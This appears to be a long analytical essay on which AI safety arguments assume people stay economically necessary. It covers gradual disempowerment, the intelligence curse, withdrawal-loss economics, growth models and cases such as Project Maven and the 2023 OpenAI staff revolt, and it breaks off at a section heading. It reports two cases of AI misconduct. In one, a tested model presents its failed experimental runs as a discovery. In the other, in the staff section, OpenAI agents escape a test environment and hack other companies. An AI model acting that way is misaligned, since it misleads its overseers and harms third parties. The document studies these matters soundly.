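# Which AI safety arguments assume that people stay economically necessary

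## Why AI safety arguments often depend on people being needed

Writers on AI safety and governance often count on ordinary people to restrain the organisations that build and use AI. Employees can refuse an order, customers can leave, and taxpayers can make a government listen. These checks work because the organisations need something from these people. If AI could supply the same thing, the checks might stop working, and any argument that relied on them would need other support.

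Take the claim that an AI company could never do anything truly reckless because its staff would refuse. Suppose the company's leaders want to release a dangerous model without testing it. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The release takes work. Somebody has to finish the model, set up the servers and keep them running.
2. The staff who do this work would see the danger, and enough of them would refuse.
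3. The company could not get the work done without them.
4. So the release does not happen, or the leaders expect a refusal and never try.

AI threatens the third premise, that the company needs its engineers. A company whose AI systems can write the code and run the servers loses little when the engineers walk out. This premise tends to go unstated because until recently no company could run without its engineers. It is natural to argue about the second premise instead, and ask whether the staff would notice, whether they would dare to act, and whether their shares in the company would keep them quiet.

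Some arguments about governments also depend on people being needed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that people staff the police and the army and can question or refuse orders, so even a dictator depends to some extent on the population that supplies the recruits. They expect automation to reduce that dependence further. They also expect trade unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives to workers. Leverage here means the ability to change what a powerful body does by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs.

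### Work, spending and taxes

People have economic leverage because they can withhold their work, their spending and their taxes. In the arguments that matter most for AI safety, they use this leverage on the companies that develop AI and on the states that might regulate those companies or use AI themselves.

People can put direct pressure on an AI developer by withholding their work or spending. Researchers can resign, and customers can cancel their subscriptions. Withholding taxes affects a developer only indirectly, through a government that answers to its taxpayers and is willing to regulate. All three can put pressure on a state, because officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out a policy, a fall in household spending weakens the economy the government depends on, and most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue. People are economically necessary to a company or state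 if it would lose much of what it wants when they withhold these things. This necessity is a matter of degree, and it needs a more exact definition before anyone can measure it.

### Two versions of a general thesis

Some writers have extended the worry about staff, customers and taxpayers to society as a whole. The most developed version is gradual disempowerment, the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose their influence step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power.

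Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People keep these systems aligned with their interests explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought and falter if they stop meeting people's basic needs. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, since money buys political influence, which can be used to make more money. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

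Their example of implicit control is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee drinkers mostly out of self-interest, because coffee drinkers have money. Nobody in the supply chain has to care about anybody else. Coffee drinkers have money mainly because someone pays them to work. If they lose that pay and nothing replaces it, suppliers no longer have a self-interested reason to serve them.

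The thesis does not depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose their place, because companies and states that kept human workers would fall behind those that did not. Sharing the proceeds would not straightforwardly solve the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

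Losing implicit control would be much less serious if explicit control, such as voting, kept its force once the state no longer depended on people economically. Kulveit and colleagues think votes would lose force too. A state that draws little revenue from its citizens and polices them with machines has less to lose by taking away their liberties, and it may go on holding elections that decide very little. This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, and they concede that the importance of implicit control is hard to recognise because nobody has lived without it. The closest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on oil income or other rents, and political scientists disagree about what their record shows.

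Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion from the motives of people in power. They argue that governments and large companies look after people because people generate taxes or profits, and because people can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. A government builds schools because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies gave their programmers free meals and did their laundry because good programmers were hard to find. Once AI generates the taxes and profits, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that scholars have described in countries rich in oil or minerals.

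Some jobs may not be safe even if customers will always want a human being to do them. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them.

The second reason for looking after people is harder to remove. Drago and Laine must also assume that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a government detect and defeat nearly any threat to its rule. They accept that strong democratic institutions can break the curse, as Norway's did with oil, so their thesis describes a default that allows exceptions. Its opening premise is stronger than necessary. Governments do some things for people from whom they expect neither money nor trouble, but the argument still holds if such care is too weak to protect most people by itself.

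The two theses overlap, and many people who accept one accept much of the other, but they describe different dangers. Under the intelligence curse, identifiable people remain in charge, at least for a while, but no longer have a reason to share. Under gradual disempowerment, even the people at the top may lose control, because competition pushes them to hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to oversee. A law that restrained the rulers might address the first danger but not the second.

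Garfinkel (2021) anticipated both theses in *Is democracy a fad?*, observing that democracy has become common only in recent centuries and that industrialisation may have helped it spread. Garfinkel argued that automation could work against democracy in two ways. As labour loses value, elites have less to gain from granting political rights. Demands for radical redistribution also grow, so elites would give up more by granting those rights. Garfinkel thought it more likely than not that dictatorship would again become the usual form of government. The essay came out before the current generation of chatbots and does not depend on any particular technology. It assumes only that machines make most labour much less valuable and that, historically, the value of labour helped produce democracy.

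### Where things stand in late 2026

At first sight, some recent figures seem to show that the process is well under way. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different method to calculate the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, but its figure also hit a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

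AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in workers' share of income. The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the reasons. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), says the recent productivity gains predate AI. Part of the fall may also come from how national income is measured. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their houses, and ITIF, a US think tank, calculates in *The false panic over workers declining share of income* that rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%.

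A more basic problem is that the labour share measures what workers are paid, which depends on bargaining as well as on how much they are needed. For example, a hospital that underpays its nurses would still have to close its wards if they all stayed at home.

Call centres give more direct evidence, because their work is mostly conversation and routine problem-solving, which chatbots can do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT launched it stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing, which makes a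 general slump an unlikely explanation. Half of the workers who move on from call centres in these countries go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Other reports describe growth. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) says that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that call centre employment is rising overseas. Some of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. The Philippine figure includes information technology and business services well beyond call centres, and work that moves from a rich country to a poorer one can raise employment there while the world total shrinks. Even on Revelio's numbers, though, almost 95% of the jobs that existed at the peak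 remain, in a trade where many people expected AI to replace workers first.

Tests of AI on real work help explain why safety arguments often assume that people are needed. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best two models satisfied 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch would still have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision. One model planned a pilot experiment so badly that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tried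 in November, including the two newest leading ones, met the employee standard.

The gap is closing on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business scholar Mollick (2026) considers Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

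Companies and governments still need people badly, so an audit of the arguments that rely on this need concerns a possible future. Today's labour market is a poor guide to how much warning there would be before that need disappeared. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another, and wages rise at first but collapse before it takes over the last task. Good pay today would therefore be compatible with people either staying necessary or being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and individuals to cut back on training for jobs they think AI will soon do, which would make people easier to replace before the technology is fully ready.

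### The replacement test

The replacement test identifies which AI safety arguments depend on people being needed. It starts from a hypothetical condition, intelligence abundance, in which AI, with robots for the physical work, can supply what people now supply, cheaply and in any quantity. We then check which of an argument's premises would still hold. Applying the test does not require predicting that this condition will occur. We can apply it to one group at a time or to everyone at once, which is useful because programmers may become replaceable long before soldiers or electricians do.

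An argument stands if the premises its conclusion depends on would remain true even if people were no longer economically necessary. The case for having outsiders test an AI model before release stands to the extent that it rests on the fact that outsiders find faults the developer missed. An argument weakens if it would still support its conclusion, but less strongly or in fewer circumstances. For example, an argument that relies on staff having leverage over their company would weaken if the company could replace them only after six months of disruption, because they would keep some leverage during those months. An argument fails if a premise it needs would become false and nothing else in the argument could replace it.

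The simple form of the argument that staff would refuse fails because its third premise is that the company cannot do the work without them, and in the test it can. The company might still cancel the release out of decency or fear of a lawsuit, but no longer because of a threatened walkout.

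## What it means to be economically necessary

Predictions about AI often confuse being paid with being needed. A hospital can depend on nurses it underpays, and a company can pay good wages to people it would hardly miss. If "people will still have jobs" turns out to be true, they will be paid, but they might still be unable to make an AI company or a government change course.

Four questions need separate answers: whether people are paid, what share of total income they receive, how much an organisation would lose without them, and whether they can use the prospect of that loss to change what it does. Pensioners, for instance, receive an income without working, and any influence they have over governments comes from something other than their work.

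A group's withdrawal loss, which can in principle be measured, is the share of output or revenue that would disappear if the whole group stopped contributing and was replaced as far as possible. Suppose a delivery firm has revenue of $100 million a year. If all its drivers quit and it put self-driving vans on as many routes as it could, its revenue would drop to $70 million, so the drivers' withdrawal loss is 30%. If the firm had more self-driving vans, the loss would be smaller, even if no driver had yet lost a job.

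Wages are a poor guide to the withdrawal loss. A wage roughly reflects what one more worker adds, while the withdrawal loss measures what would be lost if all the workers left together. Water is cheap for a similar reason, because one more litre is worth little to someone with a running tap, even though they would die without any water.

A large withdrawal loss gives people leverage only if replacing them is slow, and if they are free to stop work and organised enough to do it together. If the delivery firm needs four months to replace its drivers, a walkout costs it about 10% of a year's revenue. If it needs only a week, the walkout costs about 0.6%, and the firm may wait. Drivers who would go to prison for striking, or who cannot trust one another to stay out, have little leverage no matter how long it takes to replace them. Leverage also depends on what the drivers demand. A firm that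 would grant a pay rise to end a walkout might wait out the same walkout if the drivers wanted it to abandon its most profitable product.

### Three small economies

Suppose machines and people do the same work, so that output is the sum of machine labour and human labour. People supply one unit of labour in total, and competition sets the wage at what a unit produces, which is 1. With one unit of machine labour, output is 2, and it would fall by half if people stopped working. With 99 units of machine labour, output is 100 and would fall by 1%. With 9,999 units, it would fall by 0.01%. The wage is 1 in all three cases, so someone looking only at pay would not see that output had come to depend less on people.

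The machines' owners are even safer than these percentages suggest. When people stop working, the owners lose what those people produced but no longer pay them for it. The owners keep what their machines make, which is all they had before, so in this economy a strike costs them nothing even when it halves output. A government that draws on total output would still have less to draw on.

Machines and people usually differ in what they do well. Suppose output is (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², where K is machines and L is human labour. With K = 100 and L = 1, output is 5.5², or 30.25. Without people it is 5², or 25, so the withdrawal loss is 17%. At the margin, human labour adds 2.75 per unit, so the total wage bill is 2.75, or 9% of output. The loss is nearly twice the labour share because the wage reflects what the last hour of human work adds, and earlier hours add more.

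The gap between the labour share and the withdrawal loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace people. For production functions of this family with σ above 1, the withdrawal loss is 1 − (1 − labour share)^(σ/(σ−1)). The example has σ = 2. With σ = 1.25, the same 9% labour share would go with a loss of 38%. At σ = 1, output falls to zero without labour, however small labour's share. Economists often use the σ = 1 form for convenience, as Korinek and Lockwood do in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, without meaning to forecast the effects of a general strike.

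Suppose that people and machines have to work in fixed proportions. A container terminal's machines can move 100 containers an hour, but a human controller has to clear every move. Many people are qualified for the job, so the controller earns only as much as the terminal makes from one container an hour. The terminal can replace a controller who walks out, but it can't move any containers if every qualified controller refuses to work.

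| Economy | Output | Labour share | Withdrawal loss | Fall in owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, 1 machine unit | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Perfect substitutes, 99 machine units | 100 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Perfect substitutes, 9,999 machine units | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Imperfect substitutes, K = 100, L = 1 | 30.25 | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Fixed proportions | 100 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

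The last column assumes that owners receive everything not paid as wages. A labour share of 1% appears twice in the table, once for people whose departure would cost the owners nothing and once for people who could ruin the owners. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that people are losing leverage.

### Enslaved workers and dockworkers

Plantations in the American South could not have run without the people they enslaved. On the eve of the Civil War, cotton made up more than half of US exports by value, and planters had no other workforce ready to pick it. Enslaved people could have caused a large loss by stopping work, but this gave them little leverage because slaveholders, patrols and courts punished refusal and flight with violence, and because an owner could sell a worker's children.

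In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Wolitzky model an employer who chooses both how to reward a worker and how much to spend on coercion, which makes the worker's alternatives worse. Scarce labour raises the price of output, so the employer gains more by forcing extra effort. But it may also give workers better alternatives, which makes coercion less worthwhile. The balance between these effects could help explain why serfdom faded in Western Europe after the Black Death, while landlords in much of Eastern Europe later tightened it.

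Being necessary can therefore make people's position worse, because a ruler or employer who depends more on their work has more to gain by taking away their freedom to withhold it.

People can also regain that freedom. During the Civil War, Union armies gave enslaved people somewhere to run to. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), called what followed a general strike, in which perhaps half a million people left the plantations and deprived the Confederacy of their labour. The South had always depended on enslaved people's work, but the war gave them a better chance of escaping.

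Dockworkers show how much a small group can do when it is free to stop work. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association, roughly 0.03% of US workers, went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan analysts estimated the cost at $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or around 5% of daily US output, though much of that trade would have been delayed rather than lost. Within three days the employers had offered a raise of about 62% over six years, and the union went back to work while the two sides negotiated over automation. The contract they agreed in January 2025, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and attaches job guarantees to some new technology.

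Every condition for leverage held. Shipping companies could divert some cargo to the Pacific coast, but they could not move the ports or train thousands of crane operators in a week, and an automated terminal takes years to build. One union covered the whole East Coast. The law allowed the strike, and President Biden declined to seek a court order that could have sent the strikers back to work for 80 days.

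The dockworkers also used part of their leverage to slow their own replacement. They could do this because they bargained before the machines were in place. If automated terminals had already been running along the coast, the same strike would have done far less damage. The contract delays that automation, and the union will have to bargain again when the contract expires.

### Restrepo's model of an economy that can replace everyone

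*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where an economy ends up if AI can do every kind of work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The model assumes that people eventually discover how to do each kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's stock of compute grows without limit. Compute here means computing capacity, including the energy and equipment for physical work. Comforting a patient may take far more of it than checking an invoice, but still a finite amount.

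Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows, or its value climbs without limit. Likely examples are energy production, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work (called "accessory" in the July 2025 draft) can stay at a fixed level and a bounded price while the rest of the economy expands. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and judicial work as examples, and suspects academic economics is supplementary too.

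In the long run AI takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people handled logistics, compute would keep expanding everything else while the amount of logistics stayed fixed, so an extra hour of logistics work would become more and more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to replicate it, and firms would move compute into logistics. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, because its value never has to rise that high.

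Once AI contributes to every bottleneck, output approaches a simple form:

output = A × (Q + H) + N

Q is the stock of compute, and A is the output per unit of compute. H is the work of people who compete with AI, measured as the compute needed to replicate it. N is the contribution of everyone else, whose most demanding work is supplementary and not worth automating. If N is zero, this is the economy of perfect substitutes from the table, with compute as the machines. Restrepo proves that the economy approaches this form even if people and machines used to multiply each other's output, as long as doubling every input doubles output.

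A worker who competes with AI then earns the value of the compute that the work saves. If replicating an hour of an electrician's work takes $60 of compute, that hour is worth at most $60 to an employer. People in supplementary work that firms leave to humans earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since firms would otherwise automate the job. Wages do not fall to zero, and if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as they would be without AI. But output grows with Q while H and N stay fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

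The outlook for workers' leverage is worse than the outlook for their pay. Because output is a sum, the withdrawal loss in this limit equals the labour share, and the two shrink together. The owners of compute receive A × Q whether or not anyone works, so a general strike would not reduce their income. Restrepo points out that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, and concludes that in the AGI world, "we would not be missed."

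The model gives no date for any of this, and judging by Restrepo's figures, the limit could be far off. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all existing computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and takes a human brain's capacity to be 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers in that estimate. Compute has grown since, and a job may need much less of it than a whole brain provides. Still, people could learn how to automate everything long before they had enough compute to do it.

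How the transition happens matters a great deal for workers' leverage. In one version, compute is the scarce input. AI can already do a job, but firms have better uses for their compute and automate the job only when wages have risen high enough. Total wages grow steadily, but workers are bargaining against a replacement that already exists, so the most they can threaten firms with is the cost of diverting compute to their jobs.

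In the other version, compute is plentiful and knowledge is scarce. Nobody can automate a job until someone discovers how, and then firms do so at once. People with the last skill that AI lacks can earn a large premium, because no amount of compute will replace them. They have the most leverage just before the discovery and can lose much of it immediately afterwards. If software engineers or chip technicians are in this position, a promise they extract from an AI company while their leverage is greatest will need some way of binding the company after that leverage is gone.

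*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, questions how reliably compute will grow. Microprocessor performance improved 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though chips that do many calculations in parallel kept improving for longer. If compute stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling too, and people would keep whatever withdrawal loss they had left. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also hold back growth, though such a shortage gives leverage to whoever controls the mines.

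Thompson and colleagues also doubt the reassuring part of Restrepo's model, which assumes that workers are paid what they add to output. They warn that this might stop being true if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Competition between employers would normally keep pay at that level, but owners with enough power could suppress that competition. In Restrepo's limit, workers have no leverage to resist, so even the modest wages the model predicts would depend on institutions that people could no longer defend by threatening to stop work.

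### If some work always needs people

In the main alternative to Restrepo's picture, an economy's weakest links limit its output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. When this elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of the others.

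This limits how much partial automation can raise output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all the tasks in today's software sector infinitely well, output would rise by at most about 2%, assuming that sector makes up 2% of the economy. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy and calculate that output would rise by only 18% if machines did all of it infinitely well.

The same arithmetic gives leverage to people who do essential tasks. Doing a third of the work infinitely well adds 18%, but leaving any essential task undone stops everything. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link in the chain, as hackers or bioweapons might, can do great harm. A strike by the people who hold that link would be harmful for the same reason. Weak links would thus make AI's benefits arrive more slowly and give the remaining human workers the same leverage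 as the controller in the container terminal.

Whether they keep that position depends on which tasks machines eventually master. Jones and Tonetti consider three futures:

- Machines master every task within a finite time. Capital's share of income rises to 100%, and nobody needs human labour.
- Machines never master a small set of tasks. Capital's share falls to zero, because machine output becomes so abundant that nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining work.
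- The set of human tasks shrinks forever without quite disappearing. Capital's share settles near 37%, and people keep the rest.

Under the model's assumptions, output would fall to zero without people in the second and third futures, but people would end up with no leverage in the first. Yet when Jones and Tonetti let machines improve at the pace of the past few decades, growth looks almost the same in all three futures for the next 75 years, so people could not easily tell from growth figures which future they were in. If all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth in the three futures would diverge much sooner, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always required people.

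*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Suh, also leaves the outcome open. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest. If there is always enough highly complex work that only people can do, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a ceiling and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before that, when automation outpaces investment and crowds people into the few jobs that remain. Workers in that last situation can have collective leverage despite low pay, because their tasks may be indispensable and it would be ruinous if they all left together. But each of them is easy to replace with another job seeker, so they would gain more from a union than from a rare skill.

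Weak links alone do not guarantee that people stay economically necessary. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that improve as they gather data. They find that capital's share can keep growing even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones present his work, similarly argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The blogger therefore expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with about 10% in their faster scenario.

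Much of this disagreement comes down to whether a finite amount of compute can replace people in every kind of work. Restrepo assumes it can. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but drops that assumption for physical work. The title refers to the old observation that reasoning is easier to automate than movement and perception. Human labour then persists if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. It can also persist if every task can be automated but compute stops growing before automation pays. Workers would have great bargaining power in the first case, but in the second an employer facing a long strike could decide to pay for automation.

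People's leverage depends just as much on which tasks are essential, and the weak-link model probably overstates it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. In their equations, losing any one of these tasks brings output to zero. But power stations would keep running if professional athletes stopped playing. Sport looks like supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, and dementia care may be too, however much it matters to patients and their families. Electricians are more likely to be a bottleneck, since data centres would eventually lose power without them. If the last human jobs are more like sport than wiring, people could keep many of them and still have little leverage over an AI company.

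*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people who check AI's work will become the scarce input, because the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of checking it stays tied to how fast people can think and get feedback. These checkers would have leverage over a hospital or bank that could not use unchecked work. They would have much less over an AI company willing to deploy systems without checking them, which is the kind of company that staff are supposed to restrain in the safety arguments.

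*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) predicts that people will go on evaluating, auditing and correcting AI systems indefinitely, because standards change and new cases keep appearing. It estimates that this work could occupy 5–7% of all labour in the long run. Stopping this work would put pressure on a company only slowly, because its systems would keep what they had learned and get worse only as the world changed. In the meantime, the company could find other evaluators or automate the evaluation.

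### If customers always want people

The other reason to expect human work to last is that some customers want a person to do it. The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, therapy and handmade goods, where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

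As farming became more productive, food got cheaper and people spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research attributing over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Imas argues that if AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending should likewise move towards what richer people want more of, and thinks this will often be human attention or the exclusivity of something made by hand. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated one only 21% more. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall but expects it to stay well above zero.

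This is reasonable evidence that people will keep earning money from one another, but much weaker evidence that they will have leverage. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a numerical example that helps to show this. In the example, people consume machine-made goods K and human services L, and their wellbeing is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)). Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing, and human services up to 1.

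Suppose each person receives one unit of human services. If each person also has five units of machine-made goods, about half of all spending goes to people. With ten units, about 99% does, because everyone has nearly all the machine-made goods they could want and spends the rest of their money on human services such as concerts and company. Yet in both cases, wellbeing would fall by only about 6% if every human service vanished. The loss from withdrawing human labour can be small even when labour's share of spending is 99%, and it can be total when that share is 1%.

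Forethought also separates the production of consumer goods from the production of machines. In this version of the economy, consumers spend heavily on live music, but robots can build more robots with no human help, so a musicians' strike would not slow robot production. Even the 6% therefore overestimates musicians' leverage over an organisation whose main aim is to build more machines or win a war.

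Governments carried out a rough version of this experiment in 2020. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, many closed restaurants, theatres and gyms, while ports, power stations and hospitals stayed open. The closures were expensive and unpopular, but governments kept them in place for months, whereas none could have shut down the electricity grid for a week.

Forethought doubts that human services will keep labour's share of income high. Other things will stay scarce too, including land, patented goods and whatever helps people win contests such as wars and lawsuits. Human services also take up the customer's time. A rich person who prefers a driverless taxi will not take one with a driver even if the ride is free, and people may likewise skip even free concerts if machine-made entertainment is better.

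Thompson and colleagues take the attachment to human work more seriously. They doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is the point of sport. But they add that an economy can grow without limit once AI masters enough tasks, even if it never masters them all. People could be irreplaceable at some tasks and still be unable to slow an economy that does not depend on those tasks.

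People can also keep their jobs after an economy stops depending on them in other ways. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes an economy in which people still fill some jobs but their savings no longer help pay for new machines. Households that finance investment have leverage because they could, in principle, refuse to do so. Employment figures would not show the loss of this leverage.

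The law can also keep people necessary when the technology no longer requires them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points to rules that hold a licensed professional responsible for a decision even when AI did the analysis. If a hospital cannot legally treat anyone without a doctor's signature, its doctors can halt treatment by refusing to sign. Their leverage lasts only as long as the legislature keeps the rule, so they need some influence over the legislature that does not depend on the rule.

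## Workers, officials and soldiers who can refuse

AI safety arguments rely on three groups of people to refuse: the staff of AI companies, the soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders, and the general public, which can strike or protest. AI would probably replace these groups at different times. It may well replace AI company staff first, because their employers are working hard to automate their jobs.

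### Staff who would stop a reckless employer

An untested release is only one of the reckless plans that staff might refuse to help with. The general argument has four premises:

1. Some of the staff learn of the plan in time.
2. Enough of them object strongly enough to refuse the work or resign.
3. The company cannot carry out the plan with the people who are still willing.
4. No other company carries it out instead.

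In the best-known case, in 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to end the work, and a dozen resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

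The signers made up less than 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and most of them never threatened to leave. Google could have staffed Maven with people who had no objection. It probably gave way because good AI researchers were scarce and it did not want to lose them over a contract that was small by its standards.

The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its software. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware. Premise 4 was false in this case, and it matters most for dangers that any one company can cause on its own. If several companies could release a model that helps people make weapons, the staff at all of them would have to refuse.

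In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed current and former staff who thought they had lost leverage since the Maven protests. Layoffs had made organising harder, and Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

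AI was only part of the explanation, but one engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers. Managers who believe this have less reason to fear a walkout, even if they are wrong.

The biggest staff revolt at an AI company was over the firing of its chief executive, not over a dangerous project. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman. Within days 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, as Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* explains. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quotes a line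 that several employees posted online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is close to premise 3.

Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. Investors were pressing for the same outcome, so the staff may not have brought it about alone. Even so, the revolt showed that the staff had a lot of leverage and might not use it for safety. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and the staff helped to defeat it. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Whether or not the board had good reasons, premise 2 holds only if staff object to recklessness in particular, and they can use their leverage just as well for other ends.

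By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had publicly asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not threaten to stop work. The reason they gave was that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which amounts to doubting premise 4.

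The letter had modest immediate effects. OpenAI responded with a nonbinding statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to the work. Altman made a similar nonbinding statement for another reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment that month and hacked at least two other companies, which led him to say that developers might have to pace their work.

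The signers influenced the debate as expert witnesses. People can fill that role even if they are easy to replace, as long as they are present to see what happens. If AI takes over the research, fewer people will see a reckless plan firsthand, so premise 1 will weaken along with premise 3.

### How much AI companies still need their staff

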